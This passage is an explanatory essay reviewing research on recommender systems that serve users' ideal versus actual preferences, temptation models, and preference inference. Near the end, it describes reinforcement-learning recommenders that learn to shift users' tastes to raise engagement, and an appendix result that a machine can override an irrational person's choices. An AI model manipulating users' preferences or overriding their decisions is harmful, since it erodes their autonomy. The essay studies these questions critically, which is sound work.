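Someone may be drawn to a story about a celebrity's secret child and still wish they preferred an article about pensions. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders, one aimed at actual preferences (what a person is drawn to) and one at ideal preferences (what they would like to be drawn to). Ekstrand and Willemsen had argued seven years earlier that designers should listen to users who are unhappy with their own habits. This experiment tested whether doing so produces recommendations that people value more.

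### How the two recommenders worked

The researchers began with a training study, recruiting 1,000 people and keeping the 898 who passed attention checks. Each person saw 52 social media posts linking to news articles and rated each article four ways on a 100-point scale: how likely they were to read it now, how likely they were to save it for later, how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read it, and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to.

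The researchers set aside ten articles with large gaps between actual and ideal ratings to use as recommendations. For each article, they trained one random forest model to predict the actual rating and another to predict the ideal rating. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no splits. In an invented example, a tree might split people by whether they would save a mortgage guide for later, split both groups again by their interest in a film star's divorce, and predict a different ideal rating for each of the four resulting groups. The models used only people's "read now" and "save for later" ratings of the other 42 articles, so the researchers could predict a newcomer's ideal ratings without asking for them.

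The predictions were rough, missing the true rating by about 25 points on average. The article a model ranked first was among the person's actual top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick from ten. Khambatta and colleagues expect that technology companies could do better because they have far more data.

Tailoring also raised ideal ratings less than actual ratings. Choosing an article for each person, instead of giving everyone the most popular of the ten, raised the average actual rating from 52 to 59 but the average ideal rating only from 65 to 68. At least for these articles, people's ideals seem to have been more alike than their tastes.

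In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 articles for reading now and saving for later. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to receive the article with the highest predicted actual rating, the article with the highest predicted ideal rating, or one of the ten at random. Participants gave their first impressions and chose between the recommended article and one to be drawn at random from a set of ten. Whatever they chose, they then had to read the recommended article and say what they thought of it, so that the later ratings wouldn't depend on who had been willing to read.

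### What readers chose and how they felt afterwards

Both kinds of tailored recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The two models would have picked the same article for many participants, so the main analysis covers only the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed. The figures in the table are averages on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

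| Measure | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
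| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People were less keen to read the articles the ideal recommender chose and enjoyed them less, but thought more highly of them afterwards. The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual one was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. Ten of the researchers' eleven preregistered predictions held.

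The differences are real, but readers were only mildly enthusiastic. Even those who read the ideal articles gave an average rating slightly below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, when asked whether the article had left them better off. The extra 35 cents a month was hypothetical money, and almost half the people in a pilot study had said they would pay nothing. When offered an article matched to their ideals, 60% of people chose a randomly drawn one instead.

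Khambatta and colleagues expected the actual-preference articles to make people more likely to read similar articles in future, the outcome most closely related to user growth, but found no significant difference overall. Among participants who turned down the recommended article and read it anyway, the ideal article scored 0.27 points higher on this measure. The benefits of ideal articles in the table, such as feeling better off, did not depend significantly on whether people had wanted to read them.

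A paternalist could use this result as support, since it suggests that people can gain from reading something they would have refused. But the comparison among refusers is loose, because people who turn down finance tips probably differ from people who turn down a scandal story. The difference in effect between refusers and willing readers was also right at the threshold of statistical significance.

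### One article, read on request

How people judge a single article is a poor guide to how they would judge a whole feed. Someone may be glad to have read one article about pensions but sick of the subject by the tenth, and what people ideally want from their reading as a whole need not be the sum of what they ideally want from each article. On a real platform, people could also scroll past the recommended articles and get no benefit from them. The researchers did not contact participants later to see whether they were still pleased, or whether those who read the finance tips had saved any money. The study therefore supports a claim only about how people judge a recommendation on the day they receive it. Considered growth would require a lasting change in the reader, which the researchers did not try to measure.

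The rival recommender, which went by actual preferences, was also weaker than a commercial feed. When the researchers simulated its choices on the training data, its article scored only about 4 points higher than the ideal-preference article on how much people actually wanted to read it, and about 15 points lower on how much they ideally wanted to. A platform that has tested millions of posts on its users can presumably find something much more tempting than the best of ten news stories, so it might lose more clicks by switching to ideal preferences.

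Both recommenders predicted ratings that people gave on a slider. The actual-preference model predicted how much people would say they wanted an article, not whether they would click on it. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of self-report, and its results apply only indirectly to feeds that learn from behaviour.

### Whose ideal is it?

When someone moves a slider to show how much they would "ideally" want to read about pensions, they may be reporting their own aspiration or giving the answer they think a sensible adult should give. "Ideally" could also mean "if I had more time" or "if I were cleverer".

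Some of the results are consistent with people reporting what society approves of rather than their own ideals. If they were, their stated ideals should look alike, and personalizing the ideal recommendations did add little. The same bias could also affect how people rated the outcomes. A person who rates finance tips highly because they are respectable may say for the same reason that reading them was time well spent. The ideal articles did best on measures where people have more reason to sound responsible, and worst on enjoyment and choice, where they have less.

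But the participants' agreement is weak evidence that they were insincere. Most people say they want to be healthy and solvent, and they mean it. The participants were also rating articles online, where they had no acquaintances to impress. Their willingness to pay and to return moved in the same direction as the other benefits, although it too was only stated. Real payments would test their sincerity better, as would letting people choose today what they will receive next week.

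An ideal can also come from other people and still be one's own. Christman's test suggests a way to tell, which is whether the person would resist the desire on seeing how it developed. A woman who learns that she admires serious journalism because her father did may be happy with that, or she may resist the ideal because she realises she has been trying to please him. Finding out takes some reflection, and participants probably did little of it while rating 52 articles four times each.

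### Re-ranking Twitter by what users say they want

An audit of a real feed gives some idea of what people ask for when it is less obvious which answer sounds respectable. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study of 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each of these roughly twenty tweets, which were mixed together in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own, said whether a political tweet attacked the left or the right, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Some took part up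 to four times, for a total of 1,730 sets of answers.

The researchers used these answers to build a third feed. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, then kept the ten highest scorers and broke ties at random. In a fourth version, they took half a point off any tweet that attacked a political opponent. For ordinary tweets, this penalty is too small to rank a tweet the user wanted below one that left the user indifferent, so in effect it decides ties. The averages come from the supplement by Milli and colleagues.

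| Measure | Newest first | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User wants such tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Anger of the author (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Happiness of the reader (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Tweets attacking political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |

Users liked the engagement feed barely more than the newest-first feed, and they liked its political tweets less (0.47 versus 0.52). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking kept people on the platform for longer. The last two feeds' high scores in the first row mean little because the researchers selected the tweets using users' answers to that same question, so the other rows are more informative. Ranking by stated preference made users less angry and happier than ranking by engagement,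 though the tweets were still slightly angrier than those in the newest-first feed.

The stated-preference feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side barely changed, making up 34% of political tweets in the engagement feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed. A platform that gave people what they say they want might therefore show them less of what their opponents think, while the share of political posts attacking those opponents stayed about the same.

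Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on Facebook, which defined people's own group by race or religion. There, engagement ranking increased exposure to the user's own group and stated preferences reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly a deliberate preference, not just a reflex that shows up in clicks. If so, asking people to reflect will not reliably broaden their feeds.

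The finding also counts against the idea that stated preferences are only polite answers. Someone trying to look fair-minded would presumably have said they didn't want to see attacks on opponents, though such attacks may be respectable among their friends. The Twitter question also asked what people wanted to see, while the question about articles asked what they would ideally want. A reader who enjoys insults aimed at the other party might wish they preferred something fairer, but this survey would have recorded only that they enjoy the insults.

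Breaking ties against hostile tweets reduced the share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents to 17%, without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. By their own answers, users were no worse off. But the preference for less hostile tweets was the researchers' own, since no user had asked for gentler politics. Whether this counts as paternalism depends on its purpose. If the aim is to improve readers' lives, it is a very mild case. If the aim is to improve public debate, it is not paternalism by Dworkin's definition, because the intended benefit is not mainly to the reader, though it still puts a designer's values into the feed.

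These numbers are limited evidence. The researchers had about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them supplied by engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and 77% leaned left. Nobody used the stated-preference feeds, which were simulated, so the audit cannot show whether people would have stayed on the platform, become calmer or started to answer differently.

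### What viewing records leave out

In *Recommended Selves* (2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown gives a more general reason for asking people what they want. Brown discusses two parts of authenticity, or being true to oneself. One is volitional alignment, which means acting on desires one endorses on reflection, as in Frankfurt's account. The other is self-understanding, which includes knowing what those desires are. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather paint. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that desire and may not have noticed this for years.

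Brown shares Ekstrand and Willemsen's distrust of behaviour as evidence, and argues that relying on it obstructs volitional alignment. Someone scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. Brown lists six possible explanations:

- They enjoy such videos and would like more.
- The video caught their eye, but they have no preference between the two kinds.
- It caught their eye, but they think such videos are a waste of time and would rather have the kind they skipped.
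- It caught their eye, but they think both kinds are a waste of time and want something else.
- They had stopped to listen to their spouse and did not watch it.
- They hated it and kept watching.

The record shows twelve seconds for each of the six people, so a system that treats viewing time as approval will recommend more of the same to all of them.

The list is convincing about one video but less so about a year of viewing, because the person who was listening to their spouse won't be doing so every time they watch that kind of video. Some behaviour is also much more revealing than viewing time. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. With no reward for doing so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them, and the experiment cut average screen time by 22 minutes a day. Brown takes this as evidence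 of poor self-control, which it is, but setting a limit is also behaviour, and it shows a second-order desire fairly clearly. So the argument is stronger against relying on clicks and viewing time than against relying on behaviour in general, and some researchers have built models that try to infer people's ideals from other behaviour without asking them.

Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. The BBC journalist Ellie House has described how Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist, before she realised she was bisexual. A friend might have noticed the same pattern, but a recommender has records of things people don't tell their friends. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who let an algorithm tell them what they feel stop making up their own minds. Brown replies that the recommendations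 prompted a question, which House answered for herself.

The prompt may be misleading. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. The system chose the posts largely because of where she lives, but she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts back contact with her family to correct this. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain themselves in some detail. "Users like you watched this" would not have helped Farah unless it made clear whether "like you" referred to her habits or her postcode. Engineers do not yet have a good way to produce such explanations for the most complex systems.

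Brown's two aims also conflict. If House had controlled her recommendations completely, she would probably never have asked for sapphic music. To address this, Brown proposes controls that show users patterns in their behavior as well as let them give instructions. For example, a platform could tell users that they often engage with posts popular among a certain group and ask whether they want more.

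The same difficulty affects any system that relies on stated ideals. Before a colleague's question made the lawyer think about painting, she might have given articles on advocacy a high ideal rating, and a recommender using those ratings would have helped her become a better lawyer. A rating captures only the ideals a person recognises at the time, and those may change later.

### The higher self and the person who has it

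Recommending for an ideal self means siding with one part of a person against another. Isaiah Berlin warned about where this can lead in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He distinguished negative freedom, or how many options are open to a person, from positive freedom, or whether the person is master of their own life. He did not think self-mastery was a bad ideal, but he argued that rulers had used it to control people.

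The argument starts from the idea that if I am to master myself, one part of me must rule, usually my reason, and another part, such as my impulses, must be ruled. I may then come to think of the ruling part as my higher or real self. Other people may claim to know what that self wants better than I do, particularly if they identify it with a nation, a class or a faith. They can then force me to do something and call it setting me free, on the grounds that my real self wanted it all along.

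Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good can sometimes be justified, but he objected to pretending that it isn't coercion. In Dworkin's terms, the pretence supplies an imaginary consent. The phrase "ideal self" predates Berlin. *A Third Concept of Liberty*, in the London Review of Books, notes that his account of positive freedom closely echoes the earlier philosopher Bernard Bosanquet, who wrote of a "real" or "ideal" self.

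Khambatta and colleagues do not discuss Berlin, but they offer part of a reply to him. They point out that ordinary nudges require somebody to decide what is best for everyone, whereas their method aims at each person's own ideal. Berlin's argument depends on someone else claiming to know the reader's higher self, and nobody makes that claim if readers report their ideals themselves.

That reply is good for the 898 people in the training study but weaker for the 6,488 in the main experiment, who never reported an ideal. They said what they would read now and save for later, and the models inferred their ideals from other people's answers, with an average error of about 24 points. Someone could therefore receive finance tips because people with similar ratings had idealised them, without having stated that ideal themselves. A working service could easily reduce this problem by showing users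 the ideals it attributes to them and letting them correct them.

The designers would also have to decide how the system should respond when people reject its recommendations. If the designers treat every refusal as a lapse, nothing a user does can count as evidence that the supposed ideal is wrong. The user is then in much the position Berlin described, though being shown an unwanted article about pensions is far less serious than oppression. After repeated refusals, the system should at least ask users again what they ideally want to read.

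Even if people report accurately and sincerely what they ideally want to read, that is not enough to decide what a feed should show them. Someone may wish they were the sort of person who reads about monetary policy, yet have no desire to do so on a Friday night and no regret about skipping it. Giving such articles a high ideal rating is not the same as asking to be steered toward them. Khambatta and colleagues suggest that platforms could let people set how often certain kinds of content appear, such as more on retirement savings and less celebrity gossip. A reader who chose that setting would have consented to seeing less gossip, but one who had only moved a slider marked "ideally" would not have.

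## Inferring from behaviour what users would choose without temptation

Khambatta and colleagues had to ask people about their ideals before they could predict anyone's ideals. Platforms also run surveys, but they have far more records of what users do. Some researchers have therefore tried to infer from behaviour what people would choose without temptation, and to use that as the reference point. To do this, they need a way to tell which choices temptation caused.

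### Why a longer visit can be a worse one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of scrolling with the example of a party guest who eats most of a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. In the model, the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

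In the model, two systems share control of the user. If an item appeals to the impulsive system, the user goes straight on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the deliberate system decides whether to stay. The deliberate system also decides whether to open the app at all, and it correctly foresees how long the impulsive one is likely to keep the user there. Four quantities determine what happens:

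- *p*, or moreishness: the probability that an item hooks the impulsive system;
- *q*, or span: the probability, after each item, that the deliberate system still wants more;
- *v*: the average value of an item to the deliberate system while it is still interested;
- *W*: the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time.

A visit has a wanted part followed by an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing to the deliberate system and cost it W each in lost time. So, on average:

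Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user who expects negative utility stays away, so both figures are zero. Utility here means utility to the deliberate system, whose preferences Kleinberg and colleagues treat as the person's actual ones.

Suppose an item is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
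| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 7 |
| More moreish still | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Making the feed more moreish and making it interesting for longer both keep the user for nine items instead of six, but the first lowers their utility from 4 to 1, while the second raises it from 4 to 7. A platform that measures average time spent would count the two changes as equally successful. Even the full distribution of session lengths may not reveal the difference, because swapping the values of p and q leaves it unchanged, provided the user still visits.

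The last row shows what Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Time spent increases with p until p passes 5/6, when the user quits. If only moreishness varies, the most engaging feed is the one that gives the user no benefit and leaves them on the point of quitting.

Items that are hard to stop watching may also be the most enjoyable, so moreishness is not always bad. If v were 2 + p in this example, with q still at 0.8, utility would peak when p was about 0.55, and a designer who removed all moreishness would make the user worse off. Time spent can also be a misleading measure when nobody is tempted. People spend longer on a long series of instructional videos than on one short video that would have taught them what they needed.

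*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the model by having the deliberate system decide whether to engage with each item and the impulsive system decide for how long. It also lets the same person arrive with different intentions on different occasions.

### Separating enrichment from temptation

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) designed a recommender that tries to help users with temptation. One of them once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix by post, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight. Recommending the best film is not enough if people won't watch it, and whether they watch it depends on what else they could be doing.

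In this model, each item has some enrichment, which is what the user genuinely wants from it, and some temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks whichever option has the highest choice score:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The options include something outside the platform, such as sleep or a rival app. The table's examples come from Anwar and colleagues, but its figures are invented. It sets λ at 0.25.

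| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk about language models | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Online gambling (outside the platform) | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

If the recommender offers the talk, the most enriching item, the user leaves to gamble and gets an enrichment of only 1. Offering cat videos raises this to 2. The best choice is the science show, which gives 6, but only if the cat videos are not shown beside it, because the user would pick them. Adding an option can therefore cut the user's enrichment from 6 to 2, whereas in standard economic theory an extra option can't hurt because people can ignore it.

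Now suppose the user is a student whose alternative is revising for an exam, which has an enrichment of 8, a temptation of 4 and a score of 5. The student would watch the science show if it were recommended, for an enrichment of 6, but would turn down the talk and go back to revising, for an enrichment of 8. The talk is therefore the best recommendation.

The algorithm estimates enrichment and temptation by comparing what users picked from the items on offer with how they rated items afterwards. Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment and temptation affect both choices and ratings, but that enrichment counts for more in ratings, because rating an item takes more reflection than clicking on it. So an item that people often choose but rate poorly is probably tempting. The algorithm describes each user and item by a few numbers and adjusts these numbers until the predicted ratings and choices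 fit the records.

The answer depends on how much more reflective ratings are than choices. Suppose an item scores 7 in ratings and 5 in choices. If enrichment makes up 75% of the rating score and 25% of the choice score, with temptation making up the rest, the item has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 4. If ratings reflect enrichment alone and the choice percentages stay the same, enrichment is 7 and temptation is about 4.3. Both solutions reproduce the two scores exactly. The algorithm also estimates the percentages, but it has to rely on assumptions about how tastes are structured across users and items.

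It knows even less about life outside the platform, since it can see that a user left but not what for. Anwar and colleagues assume that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution, and that a brief survey can supply their average enrichment. The algorithm then recommends the item with the highest value of

Pr(user takes it) × its enrichment + Pr(user goes elsewhere) × average enrichment elsewhere

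This treats the enrichment of outside options as independent of their choice scores, which is awkward because enrichment is part of the choice score in the model.

Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 simulated users with 250 items and 100 outside options. Over 50 rounds, it gave users more enrichment than ranking items by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. It still did when it had to estimate everything from past data. When the outside options were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, even ranking by temptation beat ranking by enrichment, because it kept users away from those options.

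The researchers then used a newer version of MovieLens with 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record clicks, so they simulated them from the order in which people had rated films, counting films outside their sample as outside options. They also assumed that temptation had no influence on ratings. They fitted the model to this data and had simulated users with the estimated tastes choose films for 50 rounds. Their method did better than ranking by ratings or by clicks. They present this as evidence about "real items by real users", but no real user saw a recommendation, and the simulated users chose exactly as the model assumes. The tests support the claim that the method works if people are as Anwar and colleagues describe them, but not the claim that people are like that, which is harder to establish.

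### Whether it imposes only the user's own desires

Anwar and colleagues call their recommender prescriptive because it guides users towards enrichment instead of predicting what they will pick. They compare it to libertarian paternalism but deny that it is paternalistic. They argue that it adds no moral standard to the user's own desires, and that it serves the self that wants enrichment rather than the self that gives in to temptation, which an engagement-ranked feed serves.

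If enrichment is defined as whatever the user genuinely wants, a system that maximises it can't impose anything else. But a working system maximises an estimate of enrichment, and the estimate depends on the designers' view that people's ratings reflect what they genuinely want better than their choices do. A viewer might give a worthy documentary five stars out of respect and have no wish to see another. The algorithm would then treat the viewer's later choices of other things as the result of temptation.

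A recommender that chooses which self to serve is also making a decision about the user. Typical users in the simulation gave temptation three-quarters of the weight when they chose, but the recommender's objective gives it none. Hiding the cat videos, or showing a student something dull so that they leave, is paternalism about means if the student never agreed to it. A student who had asked for help with revising would have little reason to object, but might still want to know why the feed had become dull.

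### Reading value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, infer users' deliberate preferences from when they return. Someone may reopen an app an hour later because the last video hooked them. But the researchers reason that if visits keep prompting returns long afterwards, the app is probably doing that person some good.

They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, much as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. A visit raises the rate of return by

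a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

where *t* is the time since the visit, a₁ depends on how moreish the content was and a₂ on how useful it was. The b's are the speeds at which the two effects fade, and the moreish effect fades faster. In most of their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set b₁ at 4 and b₂ at 1.

With time measured in days, a moreish visit (a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.1) and a useful one (a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.4) each directly prompt half an extra visit on average, so counting those visits would not distinguish them. But immediately afterwards, the moreish visit raises the rate of return by 1.7 visits a day and the useful one by 0.8. A day later, the useful visit has the larger effect, raising the rate by 0.15 visits a day compared with 0.07 for the moreish one.

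Agarwal and colleagues proved that, given enough data, the timing of visits can separate the two effects. The proof requires that the effects fade at different speeds and that what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before, but real feeds respond to past visits all the time. The researchers tested the method only on data generated from their own model, and it needed a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user, which a real user visiting ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce. They suggest that a platform could pool the records of people who behave alike.

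Even a perfect separation would only distinguish effects that fade quickly from effects that fade slowly. Treating the slow effects as utility is a further assumption, and it fails for someone who has gone back to a gambling site every week for years. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addiction, though they cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together. The opposite error can occur when users grow. A learner who becomes fluent in Spanish has no reason to return to beginners' videos, so the method could wrongly infer that the videos were of little use.

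The models of Kleinberg et al., Anwar et al. and Agarwal et al., like Rafieian and Zuo's, hold the user's underlying preferences fixed, so they cannot represent someone who acquires new aims.

### Is there a true preference to find?

In economics, preference purification means trying to recover what a person really wants by stripping out error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it assumes a perfectly consistent chooser inside each person, surrounded by a faulty psychological shell. They see no good reason to believe that this chooser exists.

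In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, whatever time the snack was due to arrive. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so some of these choices seem to have been mistakes. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether the mistake was choosing the healthy snack or the unhealthy one.

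Infante and colleagues argue that a person's true preference can't always be defined as what they would choose with full information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control, because they might still have no settled preference. In their thought experiment, Joe, a customer in Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria, takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but never makes an error of reasoning. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, yet he may find nothing that settles how to weigh health against enjoyment. If so, he makes no error by following the same inclination as Joe and taking whatever is at the front.

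The deliberate system can't simply be treated as the inner agent either. Infante and colleagues point out that in theories of this kind deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and mainly supports it, so theorists aren't entitled to assume it has complete and consistent preferences of its own. Kleinberg and colleagues assume something close to this, since their deliberate system can always work out whether a visit is worthwhile. Anwar and colleagues avoid describing inner selves, but their algorithm still needs one stable enrichment figure for each user and item.

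Infante and colleagues accept that the objection is weaker in some cases. If two companies sell identical energy at different prices, a customer who pays more has almost certainly made a mistake. A two-system model may also be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. A viewer who deletes an app every Sunday and reinstalls it every Monday is in a similar position, but one who enjoys cat videos and, if asked, faintly wishes they had read a book is more like Joe.

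*The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck 2023) defends a form of purification that doesn't rely on an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than the quality of the reasoning behind them. A designer could then look for preferences that would be coherent for a viewer to have, without assuming that the viewer already has them. This answers the psychological complaint, but there is often more than one way to make preferences coherent, since someone who wants both early nights and late films, for example, can give up either.

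### The late-night viewer

Even if a viewer has a definite preference, behaviour alone will not reveal it. Brown credits the economist Amartya Sen with a version of this point from the 1970s. Sen held that observers need evidence besides choices, including "introspection and discussion". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a stronger version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

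One approach explains behaviour using a reward function, which gives the value of each action to the person, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's irrationality. For example, a viewer might always watch when an app offers another episode at midnight.

| Explanation | Value of watching | Value of stopping | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys it | 1 | 0 | Picks the better option |
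| Gives in | 0 | 1 | Picks the worse option at midnight |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Watches from habit |

All three predict that the viewer will watch, so observing more midnights would not help to distinguish them. Evidence from other situations seems more promising. A bedtime limit set at noon most naturally suggests that the viewer gives in to temptation at midnight, but it is also consistent with a viewer who loves late films and set the limit in a moment of guilt, in which case setting it was the lapse.

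Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) connects the two. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, does not help to choose between rival explanations of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, one of the simplest explanations is that the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes mistakes, and another is that they want nothing. Any realistic explanation also has a mirror image of about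 the same length, in which the person has the opposite wants and acts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are longer than the absurd ones because human biases are so intricate.

People can still sometimes know what others want. They judge one another's lapses all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions: beliefs about what people are likely to want, and about what counts as choosing sensibly, that they could not have got from observation alone. A recommender that infers its users' true desires from their behaviour also needs such assumptions, and its designers supply them.

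The assumptions also affect how much control the recommender takes. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine acting on an irrational person's preferences can do better by overriding that person's decisions. The more of a user's behaviour designers attribute to temptation, the stronger the case for withholding options will seem to them.

### Testing the assumptions, asking about regret and offering a choice

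Designers can concede that they need assumptions but reply that they state and test them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest putting breaks into a feed and watching who leaves. In the earlier example, two feeds each held users for nine items, of which four were unwanted in the moreish feed and one in the other. Average time spent could not distinguish these feeds, but breaks could. If a break always returned control to the deliberate system, about 44% of randomly placed breaks would end a visit to the moreish feed, compared with 11% for the other.

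*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) makes this kind of checking more systematic. It treats choices as a weighted mixture of two systems' decisions, and identifies five conditions that observable choices must meet if the model is right. If the choices meet all five, only one set of weights and preferences fits them.

Such checks can refute a theory of how people behave, but they can't establish which system's preferences should count. A user who leaves at a break may have decided on reflection to stop, or the interruption may have annoyed them. Kleinberg and colleagues say that such conclusions rest on the designer's intuition about what a feature does and "cannot be inferred from data alone".

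Kleinberg and colleagues propose surveying users about how long they had wanted to spend and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. Users of the moreish feed would report wanting five items and seeing nine. The excess of four implies that p/(1 − p) is 4, so p is 0.8. A platform could use a small survey like this to learn which content it can safely judge by time spent. It shouldn't aim only to minimise regret, though, because people who never open the app have no regret but also get no value from it.

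The snack experiment also suggests that survey answers may depend on when users are asked. A viewer may regret a film more the next morning than right after watching it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people judge their own values. In their framework, a survey answer is also behaviour, so trusting it over a click is another normative assumption. This assumption is more reasonable than treating every click as approval, and users can challenge it more easily because they know what the platform asked them.

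Anwar and colleagues suggest offering users a choice at the outset between their recommender and an engagement-based one. This would answer the charge of paternalism better than the other replies do, because a user who picked the enriching feed would have consented to it, though the choice wouldn't reveal anyone's true preference. Anwar and colleagues predict that users "would always choose our system", on the grounds that the self making the choice is the one the system serves. That prediction comes from the model, and a real offer could prove it wrong, as long as the designers did not attribute refusals to temptation. They would also have to decide what happens when someone chooses the enriching feed in the morning and asks for the engagement-based one at midnight.

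## A simulated recommender penalised for changing its users

In the models of temptation by Kleinberg, Anwar, Agarwal and their colleagues, a recommender can misread what people want but cannot change it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) instead simulated a feed that gradually alters users' tastes. They trained one recommender to maximise long-run engagement, and another that was penalised for moving users' tastes away from where they started, or from where they would have drifted without the recommender.

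### Why changing users can pay

Suppose a user's present tastes produce 5 units of engagement a day. Three days of less appealing posts, worth 3 units a day, would give the user a new taste that produces 8 units a day. Over ten days, serving the present taste produces 50 units, while changing it produces 9 + 56 = 65. A short-sighted recommender, which maximises only the next response, would never begin the change, because 3 is less than 5. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise reward over many steps, would tend to learn to change the user's taste.

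Nobody at the platform has to intend this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines a system as having an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. Some tastes are more rewarding to serve because the platform has more content to suit them. A strong liking for one kind of thing may also produce more engagement than a mild interest in many, and predictable people are easier to serve. Carroll and colleagues point out that the usual engagement measures don't account for the change itself. A system could completely replace someone's tastes and still score well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

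A short-sighted recommender has no incentive to plan changes in its users, but it still influences them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) examines an algorithm that treats users' tastes as fixed while its recommendations change them.

### Tastes as directions on a circle

In the simulation, a vector (a list of numbers) represents a user's preferences, and another represents each item. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives the engagement:

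Engagement = u · x

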